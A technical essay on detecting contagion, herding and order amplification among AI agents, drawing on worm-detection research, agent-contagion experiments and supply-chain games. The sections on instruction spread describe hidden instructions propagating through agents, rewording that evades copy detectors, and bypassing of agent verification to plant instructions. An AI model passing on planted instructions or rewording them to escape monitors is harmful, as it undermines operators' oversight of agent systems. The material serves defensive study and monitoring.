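*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives doubling times for two worms that attacked Microsoft server software. The last two rows of the table extrapolate from those rates.

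| | Code Red (July 2001) | Slammer (January 2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | About 360,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Early doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| From 1 machine to 1,000 | 6 hours | 85 seconds |
| From 1,000 machines to the final total | 5 hours | 53 seconds |

Slammer's growth slowed as it used up the available bandwidth, and it took about ten minutes to infect 90 percent of vulnerable machines. Many network operators blocked its traffic within an hour, a quick response for humans, but even the first acted long after nearly every vulnerable machine was infected. An administrator who noticed Code Red when it had infected 1,000 machines would have had several hours to respond.

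*Internet Quarantine* simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses and ten random attempts a second from each infected machine. At that rate, an infected machine finds a new victim about every 20 minutes. If defenders block each machine within 20 minutes of its infection, it infects fewer than one other on average (a branching ratio below 1), and the outbreak dies out. The simulations gave the same 20-minute limit. Defenders would have about 50 minutes against a worm whose infections doubled every 37 minutes, rather than every 14 as in the simulation.

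Each Slammer machine initially infected about seven others a minute, which would have left defenders 8.5 seconds per machine. (By the equation, that rate implies doubling every 6 seconds, so the published doubling time may be a little too long.)

Defenders have more time if they can recognize the worm's content and block every copy at once. In the same simulations, this worked if they reacted within two hours. But coverage has to be nearly complete. Against a worm ten times as fast as the simulated Code Red, filters at the 100 best-connected internet providers could not keep infections below 18 percent, however quickly they reacted.

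### Delaying connections to new machines

A detector can act within seconds if it watches each machine for behavior that worms need and ordinary users don't. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson observed that an infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections and mostly returns to machines it contacted recently.

Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, turned this into a program that runs on each computer. It keeps a list of five recently contacted addresses and lets connections to them through immediately. If the list is full, connections to any other address wait in a queue, and the program releases one waiting address per second. If the queue reaches 100 connection requests, the program blocks all further connections.

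| | New connections attempted per second | Time until blocked | Connections that got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm, slow setting | 20 | 5.44 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm, faster setting | 100 | 0.91 seconds | 1 |
| Nimda, a real worm | 120 or about 200 (the paper gives both) | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

Each second, the queue grows by the number of new connections minus one. At 20 new connections a second, it should fill in 5.3 seconds, which is close to the measured time. At two a second, it takes 100 seconds. At one a second, it never fills, so a worm that stayed at that rate could contact 86,400 new machines a day.

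The evidence on false alarms is encouraging but limited. Researchers who installed the throttle reported no problems, and it flagged no legitimate traffic as a worm in a simulation using traffic from their company's network. Twycross and Williamson called these results preliminary and gave no error rate.

The throttle protects other people's machines more than the one it runs on, so it needs wide adoption. In a test with 16 vulnerable computers, Nimda infected all of them in just over 20 minutes when none had the throttle. When three quarters had it, Nimda infected about half in the same time. A throttle that only delays connections, without the cutoff at 100, is weaker. *Internet Quarantine* estimates that it could slow a worm up to tenfold if every machine used it, but growth would remain exponential. Slammer would then have needed about 23 minutes to reach 75,000 machines instead of a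 little over two.

### Testing for failed connections

A worm that picks addresses at random usually finds nothing there. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, use these failures to identify outside machines that are scanning a network. Their method, the threshold random walk, updates a score each time the outside machine tries an address for the first time.

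The score is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed outcomes if the machine is a scanner divided by their probability if it is benign. The standard settings are based on success rates of 80 percent for a benign machine's connections and 20 percent for a scanner's. The score starts at 1, and each failure therefore multiplies it by 0.8/0.2 = 4, while each success divides it by 4. The method classifies the machine as a scanner if the score reaches 99 and as benign if it falls to about 0.01. These limits follow from the chosen targets of a 99 percent chance of catching a scanner and a 1 percent chance of flagging a benign machine.

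Suppose a machine's first six connections are two failures, a success and three more failures. The score goes 4, 16, 4, 16, 64, 256, and the method flags the machine at the sixth. Four failures in a row would have been enough. In theory, a scanner needs 5.4 attempts on average to reach the limit.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on a day of traffic at each of two research laboratories. It flagged scanners after four or five addresses on average, while an existing detector that counted addresses needed about 21 at the larger laboratory. The method wrongly flagged 33 of the 2,811 benign machines there, or 1.2 percent. Of those 33, 29 were web crawlers, which visit sites automatically to index them, or proxies, which pass on traffic for many users.

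The method flagged 27 of 32 known web worms at the larger laboratory and 45 of 51 at the smaller one. Those totals exclude machines that tried fewer than four addresses, which the method could not have judged. Including them lowers the results to 27 of 37 and 45 of 69. The accuracy figures for less obvious scanners also deserve caution, because the researchers had identified those scanners by their high share of failed connections, which is what the method measures, and they call their own argument "nearly circular".

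*Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combines an improved version of this test with a limit on connection rates.

### Looking for steady growth

The throttle and the random walk check one machine at a time. Zou, Gao and colleagues, in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, look instead for the growth of the whole outbreak. They monitor stray traffic, such as packets sent to unused addresses, for a trend rather than a high volume.

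They estimate the growth rate with a Kalman filter, a method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. At each interval, the filter predicts the next count from its current estimate, compares that with the actual count, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error. The fraction is large while the estimate is uncertain and small when the counts are noisy. During a worm's early growth, the estimate should settle at a positive value, whereas ordinary noise makes it move around zero.

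Suppose a range of unused addresses normally receives 10,000 packets a minute, and harmless bursts often raise this to 15,000. An alarm based on volume has to be set above 15,000. A worm whose traffic doubles every minute adds 200 packets in the first minute, then 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400, so the volume alarm sounds in the sixth minute. The growth rate might be clear by the fourth. A faulty server that suddenly adds 8,000 packets a minute would set off the volume alarm at once, but its traffic would not grow after the first minute.

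In this example, watching the trend gains two doublings of warning time. That would have been over an hour for Code Red and 17 seconds for Slammer, provided the monitor took counts every second or so. Waiting longer to confirm that the rate is steady reduces false alarms but uses up the time gained. The filter can also flag harmless growth as a worm, such as the rise in traffic every morning, and it doesn't identify the infected machines.

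### Three hard cases

The detectors fail in different situations.

| | Throttle | Threshold random walk | Growth trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm that tries one new machine every ten seconds | Lets it through | Flags it after about five visible attempts | Works once enough machines have the worm |
| Worm that uses its victims' contact lists | Works only if the worm sends quickly | Declares it benign | Fails on unused addresses, but works on a count of affected machines |
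| Web crawler | Delays it and may cut it off | Flags it if many links are broken | Ignores it, because one crawler's traffic doesn't keep growing |

The random walk moves one step per attempt, so it doesn't matter whether the attempts take a second or a day. But a network receives only the attempts aimed at its own addresses. A random scanner that tries ten addresses a second reaches a laboratory with 512 addresses only about once every ten days, so a worm can scan quickly and still look slow to the laboratory.

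Contact lists are a more basic problem because the addresses on them work, and the random walk test classifies a machine as benign and stops testing it after four successful connections. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, therefore applied the same kind of sequential test to the rate at which a machine contacts new destinations, which can be measured without any failed connections. *Virus throttling for instant messaging* analyzed users' contact lists and concluded that malicious software would spread through them more slowly and less widely than others had predicted. Throttling at the messaging server would reduce the damage much further.

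Crawlers have to contact many machines to do their job. Jung and colleagues suggest requiring stronger evidence before blocking them, or letting the block expire. An operator can also keep a list of exempt programs, though a worm on an exempt machine would go unnoticed.

### What changes with agents

Like a slow worm with a contact list, an agent that passes on the urgent tip could escape these detectors. If the purchasing agent sent the tip to 40 suppliers it already deals with, one a minute, every message would arrive, so the random walk would clear the agent after the fourth message. The throttle would delay each message by about a second at most. Extending the throttle's list from five addresses to all known contacts would remove even that delay.

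New contacts and failures are still useful signals for agents with narrow jobs. If the purchasing agent starts writing to hundreds of strangers, or keeps requesting files it has no permission to read, an operator should look into it. But a habit can spread without producing either signal.

An operator can still use the growth trend by counting agents that show the behavior instead of stray packets. If the number of purchasing agents that mark all their requests urgent is 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21 in five successive hours, it is growing by about 60 percent an hour, though a graph of total messages would hardly change.

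### How far instructions have spread in experiments

*Mind Viruses* (2026) measures this kind of spread by pairing agents for conversations. Each agent's chat history is erased between sessions, so an agent can carry an idea forward only in its files. The researchers start with one agent that has the idea and let it talk to several that don't. Another AI model then checks the files those agents changed to judge whether they adopted the idea. The researchers repeat this with the new carriers to see whether the idea survives beyond the first recipients.

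According to the paper, an idea tends to spread exponentially when agents interact with more than 1/p others, where p is the probability that each contact passes it on. If one in five recipients adopts the urgent tip, exponential spread requires more than five contacts per agent. The condition is equivalent to a branching ratio above 1, and an operator can lower that ratio by limiting how many others each agent writes to.

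*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked how instructions spread through larger simulated groups. An agent infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This number fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out, so a drop doesn't prove that a defense is working. When the instructions started from the same three agents, they reached nearly every agent running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but some agents running GPT-5.6 Luna stayed uninfected in every simulation.

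The instruction spread very unevenly, which the averages don't show. Across 12 runs, 53 percent of infected agents infected no others, while the 20 percent that spread it most caused 69 percent of transmissions. An operator who inspected a few infected agents at random could easily conclude that the instruction wasn't spreading. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run, which suggests checking such agents first.

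Data from Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, are harder to interpret. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts telling agents to do something were common, and that the risky ones were more likely than others to draw replies enforcing norms. The study has no records of what readers did next, so it can't show whether agents adopted the instructions that others shared.

Some apparent contagion on Moltbook may have a common source. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), every agent downloads the same instruction file from the site every 30 minutes and follows it as a checklist. If the site added a new habit to that file and agents checked in at evenly spread times, the number of agents with the habit would rise at a constant rate for half an hour and then stop rising, whereas contagion would start slowly and accelerate. Agents that had never read each other's posts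 would also adopt the habit. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that some people bypassed the site's agent verification to run high-volume campaigns of spam and hidden instructions, so many copies of a text may also come from one person.

### Tracing copies from message to message

Copying is the most direct sign of contagion, because the recipient sends on something it received. Chen and Heidemann (2004), in *Detecting Early Worm Propagation through Packet Matching*, tested for a simple form of copying by comparing the port numbers of incoming and outgoing connections. A port number indicates which service a connection is for, so a worm that enters through one port often leaves through the same one. The method needs neither a baseline nor knowledge of the worm's content.

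An operator can compare the instructions in each message an agent sends with those it received earlier from someone else. The comparison should leave out quoted text, since an ordinary email reply often includes the whole message it answers. The operator can then count the agents that have both received and sent each instruction, and watch whether that count grows steadily.

A harmless tracer can show how easily text spreads between agents before anything goes wrong. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) gave groups of five agents a random codeword unrelated to their task and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. The researchers removed invisible characters and surrounding quotation marks and standardized the text's encoding before searching for the codeword, so that trivial changes would not hide a copy. A meaningless word may spread differently from a tip that looks useful, so the test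 measures the connections between agents better than their willingness to follow instructions.

Rewording is a bigger problem. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, agents often kept the goal of an instruction but rephrased the part about passing it on. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the infection rate was 0.98 counting all agents that took on the goal, but 0.71 counting only those that also kept the instruction to spread it. A detector that required both parts would have missed more than a quarter of the affected agents. Comparing meanings instead of words would catch more, but George and colleagues found that relying on similar meaning alone produced many false alarms when they looked for repeated work.

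Some copying is useful. A message such as "The office is closed on Friday, please tell your suppliers" spreads the same way as the urgent tip, and only its content shows that it is harmless. An operator might therefore hold back copies of a fast-spreading instruction until a person has read one.

Blocking the instruction this way should give defenders more time than isolating agents one by one, as it did for worms. But *Internet Quarantine* points out that if a worm changed its content with every copy, defenders might need a separate filter for each infected machine, and the advantage would disappear. Instructions that agents reword at every step come close to that case.

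## Herding: normal volume and shrinking variety

Unlike contagion, herding can happen without messages, because agents copy each other's visible choices instead of judging independently. Suppose 200 hospital purchasing agents each need gloves, ten suppliers sell them, and the ordering website shows how many orders each supplier has received. If the agents judged independently, they would spread their orders over six suppliers. Instead, 170 of them choose the supplier with the highest count.

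*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) says that an investor herds if learning what others decided reverses her own decision. It calls herding "spurious" if investors with similar problems and similar information independently reach the same decision. AI agents can agree in this second way because they run on the same model, which tends to make the same choice in the same situation. They can also agree because the evidence is good, for example if one supplier is clearly the cheapest and has gloves in stock.

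| Why the agents agree | If they can't see each other's choices | If some switch to a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | Agreement falls | Agreement may continue |
| Shared model | Agreement continues | Agreement should fall |
| Good evidence | Agreement continues | Agreement continues |

In all three cases, the website receives 200 orders, the same number as if the agents had split them evenly. Costs, retries and waiting times can stay normal too. The branching ratio n is 0, because every hospital needed gloves anyway and no order triggers another, so herding isn't runaway activity by this measure. But the favorite's share of the orders does reinforce itself, since each order makes the next agent more likely to choose the same supplier.

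### Why a sensible agent might copy

Copying can be rational for each agent and still produce a bad result. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines an information cascade as a situation where an agent's best choice no longer depends on its own information. Suppose each agent has a private hint about which of two suppliers is better, and the hint is right 55 percent of the time. Agents see earlier choices but not earlier hints, and they toss a coin when the evidence is balanced.

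If the first two agents choose supplier A, the third should choose A even if its own hint favors B. Its hint cancels the first agent's, and the second agent's choice is still slight evidence for A. The fourth agent and every later one are in the same position. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that a cascade starts within the first four agents more than 93 percent of the time. With hints this weak, it settles on the worse supplier in 43 percent of cases.

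170 orders may therefore contain the information of only two agents. This also makes a cascade fragile, because a little new public information can outweigh those two hints and send everyone to another supplier.

### An experiment with 168,480 agents

Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006, let people download unfamiliar songs and showed some participants how often others had downloaded each song. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with AI agents running on 13 language models. Each agent had an invented persona with an age, a country and favorite genres. It looked at the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend.

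For each model, the researchers created 17 separate "worlds". Agents in a world acted one after another and exchanged no messages.

| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What the agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with each song's recommendations so far |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | The same counts, with the most recommended songs first |

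Every group of 720 agents made 2,880 picks, whether or not the agents herded. Each agent could recommend from zero to four of its picks, so the number of recommendations could vary, but the outcome measures use only each song's share of the total.

### Measuring divergence and unpredictability

A smaller example with three songs shows how the two main measures work.

| Share of recommendations | Song A | Song B | Song C |
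|---|---|---|---|
| Independent world | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Influence world 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Influence world 2 | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the shares in an influence world, p, have moved from the shares in the independent world, q:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For world 1, this is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.39. For world 2, it is about 0.20. It would be zero if the shares matched those in the independent world. A song that nobody recommended in the independent world would make the result infinite, so Hashemi and colleagues added half a recommendation to every song's count before calculating the shares.

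Unpredictability is the average difference in shares between influence worlds. Between worlds 1 and 2, the shares differ by 60, 10 and 50 percentage points, an average of 40 points, or 0.40. The researchers had eight worlds, so they averaged over all 28 pairs.

If both worlds had ended with the shares of world 1, the divergence would still be 0.39 but the unpredictability would be zero. A constant bias toward song C could produce that result. High unpredictability suggests that the winner depended on chance differences in the early choices.

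### What happened when agents could see the counts

Visible counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models under weak and strong influence. Five of the models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. The eight without one had an average unpredictability of 0.003 when agents chose independently and 0.029 under strong influence. They diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong.

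Hashemi and colleagues also checked whether the recommendations of the first 30 agents in a world predicted those of later agents. The table compares that correlation with the one between a song's popularity and its independent appeal.

| | First 30 and later choices, weak | Popularity and independent appeal, weak | First 30 and later choices, strong | Popularity and independent appeal, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
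| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. Under strong influence, the choices of its first 30 agents predicted later choices almost perfectly (0.998), while independent appeal hardly mattered (0.118). Someone who controlled the first few agents could probably have chosen the winner. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes a related danger. It derives tipping points at which a few adversarial agents can permanently shift a whole population, even if they later stop.

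The language models' average divergence was about nine times that of people under weak influence and four times under strong influence, but individual models varied widely. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, and three reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people.

People also corrected themselves more reliably than the models did. The researchers compared the earlier and later halves of each world's recommendations with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the models, some worlds moved closer and others moved away, and the average change under strong influence was about zero. This lack of reliable correction is what the paper means by a runaway cascade. The cascades might still have corrected themselves if the worlds had continued past 720 agents.

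Under strong influence, letting agents pick 12 songs instead of four reduced every model's divergence, from an average of 1.19 to 0.75. An operator might therefore weaken herding by making agents examine more options before they choose.

### How far the song results carry over

The comparison between models is much stronger than the comparison with people. All the models received the same songs and prompts, whereas the people in Music Lab listened to different songs, downloaded them instead of recommending them, and chose how many to try. Under weak influence, people saw a grid instead of a list. They also favored songs near the top of a randomly ordered list far more than most models did. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people.

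Songs are also a matter of taste. The prompt asked agents whether they would recommend a song to others, and earlier recommendations are reasonable evidence of what others like, so following them isn't clearly a mistake. A purchasing agent can compare the recommendation count with prices and delivery times, which might make it less likely to herd. But if quality is hard to check, it might rely on the count even more. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because its agents had no incentive to be accurate and every population ran on a single model.

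### Agreement without copying

Even the agents that couldn't see any counts made concentrated choices. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every song has an equal share of the choices and approaches 1 when one song has them all. It averaged 0.45 in the worlds where agents chose independently and 0.19 among people choosing independently. The agents and the people chose from different songs, but the gap is what one would expect if agents running on the same model share tastes despite their different personas.

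Anthropic reported more examples in August 2026. In an early version of a game-building experiment, all the agents came online at once, and 18 of the 30 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, agents in several separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

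Anthropic lists these under "failures from conformity", but attributes them to the agents' shared model, context and supporting software. That explanation fits the story titles well, since agents in separate runs could hardly have copied each other. It's less certain for another group, whose agents could communicate. Anthropic asked each of them to create something impressive, and over half built either ray tracers, which render images, or compilers that can compile themselves. These are all selected anecdotes without a comparison group, and Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents will have different backgrounds and won't all run on its models.

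Using several models may help less than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Counting only errors excludes cases where the models agreed because both knew the answer. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

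### Do more capable models herd less?

In the song experiment, models that scored higher on a general intelligence index strayed less from the choices they made independently. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence result fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Yet *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, the September 2026 study with the simulated market described earlier, found that correlated behavior grows with capability.

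That finding came from a separate test in which seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and fair value, then measured how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models matched more closely, and sharing a provider made no significant difference.

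These results are compatible because the trading models couldn't see each other's answers. Hashemi and colleagues measured how much seeing other agents' choices changes a model's behavior, while the trading test measured how similarly different models behave independently. A highly capable purchasing agent could ignore the order count and still pick the same supplier as every other highly capable agent.

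Some of the remaining similarity in the trading result may be a sensible response to common evidence, because the scenarios also varied price trends, volatility and analysts' views. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, so they amount to far fewer than 21 independent observations.

If the correlation is real, adding agents can't average it away. For N agents whose remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

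$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. In the trading test, one model's variance was 0.021, and adding models could not bring it below 0.010. Whether this does harm depends on the information the agents share. When every agent in the simulated market received false commentary saying that the displayed fair value was too high, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with noise traders alone.

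The results in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) are harder to reconcile with the song experiment. Agents reviewed credit applications in sequence and could read earlier agents' reasoning. Small models agreed about 90 percent of the time and corrected 20 percent of errors, while large models agreed over 99.9 percent of the time and corrected almost none. The large models may have deferred more, perhaps because a well-argued explanation persuades them when a bare count would not. But they might have reached the same decisions without reading each other's reasoning, and an agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two.

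### Indicators of herding

Concentration is the easiest indicator to calculate. One version is the effective number of choices, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which is 10 if ten suppliers have equal shares and 1 if one supplier has 100%. In the three-song example, it is 2.6 in the independent world, 2.3 in world 1 and 1.5 in world 2. A check of concentration alone would probably miss world 1, which looks almost as varied as the independent world even though its choices diverged further than those in world 2.

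For free text, an operator can measure the similarity between agents' outputs. The Vendi score uses embeddings to estimate the effective number of distinct ideas in a set of texts. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared this score with experts' judgments of which of two sets of research proposals was more diverse. The score matched the experts' judgments 87 percent of the time, and a simpler measure, the average distance between texts, matched them 81 percent of the time. When agents held their discussions in groups of seven instead of three, the Vendi score of their proposals rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

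An operator can also check how well early choices predict later ones. But a supplier that really is the best will lead from the start and stay ahead, so this indicator needs a comparison too.

| Indicator | Herding | Shared model | Good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of choices | Usually high | High | High |
| Similarity between outputs | Usually high | High | High |
| Early choices predict later ones | Yes | Often | Often |
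| Divergence from a control group | High | Near zero | Near zero |

Only the control group separates herding from the other explanations. Its agents have the same model, instructions and evidence but can't see what others chose, as in the independent worlds.

### What a control group costs

Hashemi and colleagues assigned 1,440 of each model's 12,960 agents, or 11 percent, to the independent world. A smaller population needs a larger fraction in its control group. If a supplier's independent share is 10 percent, the standard error of the estimate is almost 7 percentage points with a control group of 20 hospitals, 3 points with 100, and 0.8 points with 1,440.

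The agents in the control group also lose potentially useful information. If other buyers are leaving a supplier because it has stopped delivering, the hospitals that can't see this may keep ordering from it. The operator has to hide the count and any reviews or messages that reveal popularity. Even then, a control group can't measure unpredictability, because that requires several parallel worlds and a live market has only one history.

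An operator that runs the agents itself can replay past decisions instead. It gives an agent the same task and evidence with the counts removed and records the choice without placing an order, so no hospital has to order without the counts. At an assumed five cents per decision, 1,000 replays would cost $50. The website can't do this because it doesn't control the agents, but it could hide the count from a random share of visitors.

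*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) measured how likely an agent was to share a post after different numbers of its contacts had shared it, then used those probabilities to predict how the post would spread through a network. The predictions closely matched full simulations, but only when the measurements accounted for the agent's total number of contacts. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but when 20 of 100 had shared it, the probability was between 20 and 94 percent, depending on the post.

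This method can require a lot of computation. The researchers queried the model 200 times for each combination of contacts and sharers, or over two million short queries per post. They tested one small model on four political posts, with agents that had no memory, so operators would need to measure their own agents.

### Combining message meaning with network shape

When agents exchange messages, the pattern of who influences whom provides another signal. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution*, convert each message into an embedding and draw a network in which a link is stronger when one agent's message resembles another's previous message. They then calculate the curvature of each link:

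$$\kappa_{ij} = 1 - \frac{W_{ij}}{d_{ij}}$$

Here d is the number of steps between agents i and j in the network, and W is the average distance between i's contacts and j's contacts when the two sets are matched as closely as possible. If two directly linked agents have exactly the same contacts, W is 0 and the curvature is 1, which can indicate an echo chamber. If their contacts are two steps apart on average, the curvature is −1, and the link is a bottleneck between separate groups.

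High curvature is also normal in a close-knit team, so the method learns from healthy runs how meaning and curvature usually change together. It then predicts both for the next round and raises an alarm when the prediction error is unusually large.

The researchers tested it on about 2,000 normal and 2,000 risky runs with 12 to 15 agents each. Each detection score in the table is the probability that a risky run ranks above a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Lead time is the number of rounds between the alarm and the first visible violation.

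| | Meaning alone | Curvature alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score, attacks | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Detection score, failures without an attack | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Lead time, attacks | 5.8 | 7.4 | 10.2 |
| Lead time, failures without an attack | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

In healthy runs chosen for their high curvature, the combined method raised false alarms 7 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for curvature alone. Ten rounds of warning would be valuable, but the runs were synthetic, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may not capture the delays and human involvement in real systems. The lead time for failures without an attack is also hard to interpret, because the paper reports no visible violations in those runs to measure it from.

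The tests covered harmful behavior and coordination breakdowns in general, not herding specifically. In the song experiment, the method would have had no messages to analyze, because the agents influenced each other only through a public count. The method also learns what is normal from past runs, so if agents on a shared model already resembled each other in those runs, it would treat that similarity as normal.

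## Negotiation and procurement: escalation and amplified orders

Herding agents end up making the same choice, but agents on opposite sides of a deal have different goals, and their reactions can push them further apart. In escalation, each side's response makes the other's next response stronger. Suppose a hospital's agent offers $8 for a box of gloves and a supplier's agent asks for $12. After a refusal, the hospital's agent lowers its offer to $7, the supplier's agent raises its price to $14, and the hospital's agent drops to $5. The gap has grown from $4 to $9.

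Hard bargaining can last longer than escalation and sound just as hostile, but the positions stay the same or move closer together. An agent that repeats $8 ten times because the hospital can't pay more is bargaining hard. The two glove agents described earlier don't escalate either, since every change they make is 20 boxes. Escalation, hard bargaining and the glove exchange all have a branching ratio of about 1 while they last, because each message prompts one reply, and they differ only in the size of the responses.

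Order amplification occurs when small changes in demand become large changes in orders further up a supply chain. It can happen without a conflict, and it resembles sensible stockpiling, in which a buyer orders enough to cover the loss it expects. If a strike has a 50 percent chance of stopping deliveries for two weeks and a hospital uses 100 boxes a week, the expected loss is 100 boxes. Ordering 100 extra boxes once is a reasonable precaution, but ordering 400 is not.

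### The bullwhip effect

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, describe the bullwhip effect: orders vary more than sales, and the variation grows with each step away from the customer. Procter & Gamble, for example, found that its distributors' diaper orders varied more than consumer demand alone could explain. The usual measure is

$$\text{variance ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of orders}}{\text{variance of demand}}$$

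and a value above 1 means amplification.

Suppose a hospital buys gloves from a distributor, which buys from a wholesaler, which buys from a factory. In week 2 the hospital uses 108 boxes instead of the usual 100 and runs short. Each buyer orders enough to replace what it used or sold, plus half of any increase to avoid another shortage. When its use or sales fall, it subtracts half of the decrease. Orders reach the factory within the same week.

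| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Total | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's use | 100 | 108 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 608 | 1 |
| Hospital's orders | 100 | 112 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 608 | 2.8 |
| Distributor's orders | 100 | 118 | 88 | 102 | 100 | 100 | 608 | 8.7 |
| Wholesaler's orders | 100 | 127 | 73 | 109 | 99 | 100 | 608 | 28.7 |

When use rises 8 percent for one week, the factory's weekly orders jump to 127 boxes and then fall to 73. Each company orders 608 boxes over the six weeks, so the totals don't show these swings.

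Buyers don't have to be irrational for this to happen. Lee and colleagues model a retailer that minimizes its costs and knows that a busy week tends to precede another. If a fraction ρ of each week's deviation carries over to the next and goods take v weeks to arrive, their result implies a variance ratio of

$$1 + \frac{2\rho\,(1-\rho^{v+1})(1-\rho^{v+2})}{1-\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.5, the ratio is 1.75 for immediate delivery and about 2.6 for a two-week delay. The model assumes that the retailer can return excess stock for free.

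Lee and colleagues identify three other causes. Buyers order in batches to save on transport and paperwork, they stock up during discounts, and they inflate their orders when they expect a supplier to ration its goods. Inflated orders can turn amplification into escalation. Suppose two hospitals need 100 boxes each, and a supplier with only 150 boxes divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 100, each gets 75. If one orders 200, it gets 100 and the other gets 50, so the other has a reason to order 200 too. Each then gets 75 again, but the supplier has orders for 400 boxes.

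The main restraint on over-ordering is the risk that supplies turn out to be sufficient and the buyer has to keep what it ordered. Free returns and easy cancellation weaken this restraint. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend dividing scarce goods according to past sales and using contracts that limit how far a buyer can change its forecast as delivery approaches.

### Why the price may not move

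Of the four causes, only discounts involve a change in price. If a contract fixes the price of gloves for a year, a box costs the same in week 2 as in week 1, even while orders to the factory swing by more than a quarter. The supplier that rations its 150 boxes doesn't raise the price either. A negotiation has no agreed price until the end, and the offers before then are usually private.

### Language models in supply-chain games

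Most experiments use versions of the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next company in line. Goods arrive after a delay, and each player normally sees only its own customer's orders.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, gave AI agents all four roles in a supply chain and told them how customer demand varied. Order variance still rose by 74 to 82 percent along the chain, depending on the model. With all four models, orders varied less when the agents could see every company's inventory. Without that information, the median order variance was between 12 and 23, compared with 20 and 31 in two studies of people. The human averages were far higher, mostly because of a few extreme teams.

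An agent team that performs well once may perform badly the next time. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, repeated a 25-week game 30 times with identical customer demand. Teams running on GPT-5 mini had an average cost of 3,927, but their worst run cost 8,644. With Qwen-3 4B, the differences between runs grew over time and further up the supply chain. Taking a majority vote among 10 or even 100 sampled answers for each order didn't fix this. A fixed budget cut GPT-5 mini's average cost by 25 percent because it blocked very large orders after an agent ran out of stock. Average results could still be good despite the unreliability, and the best setup cost up to 80 percent less than teams of students.

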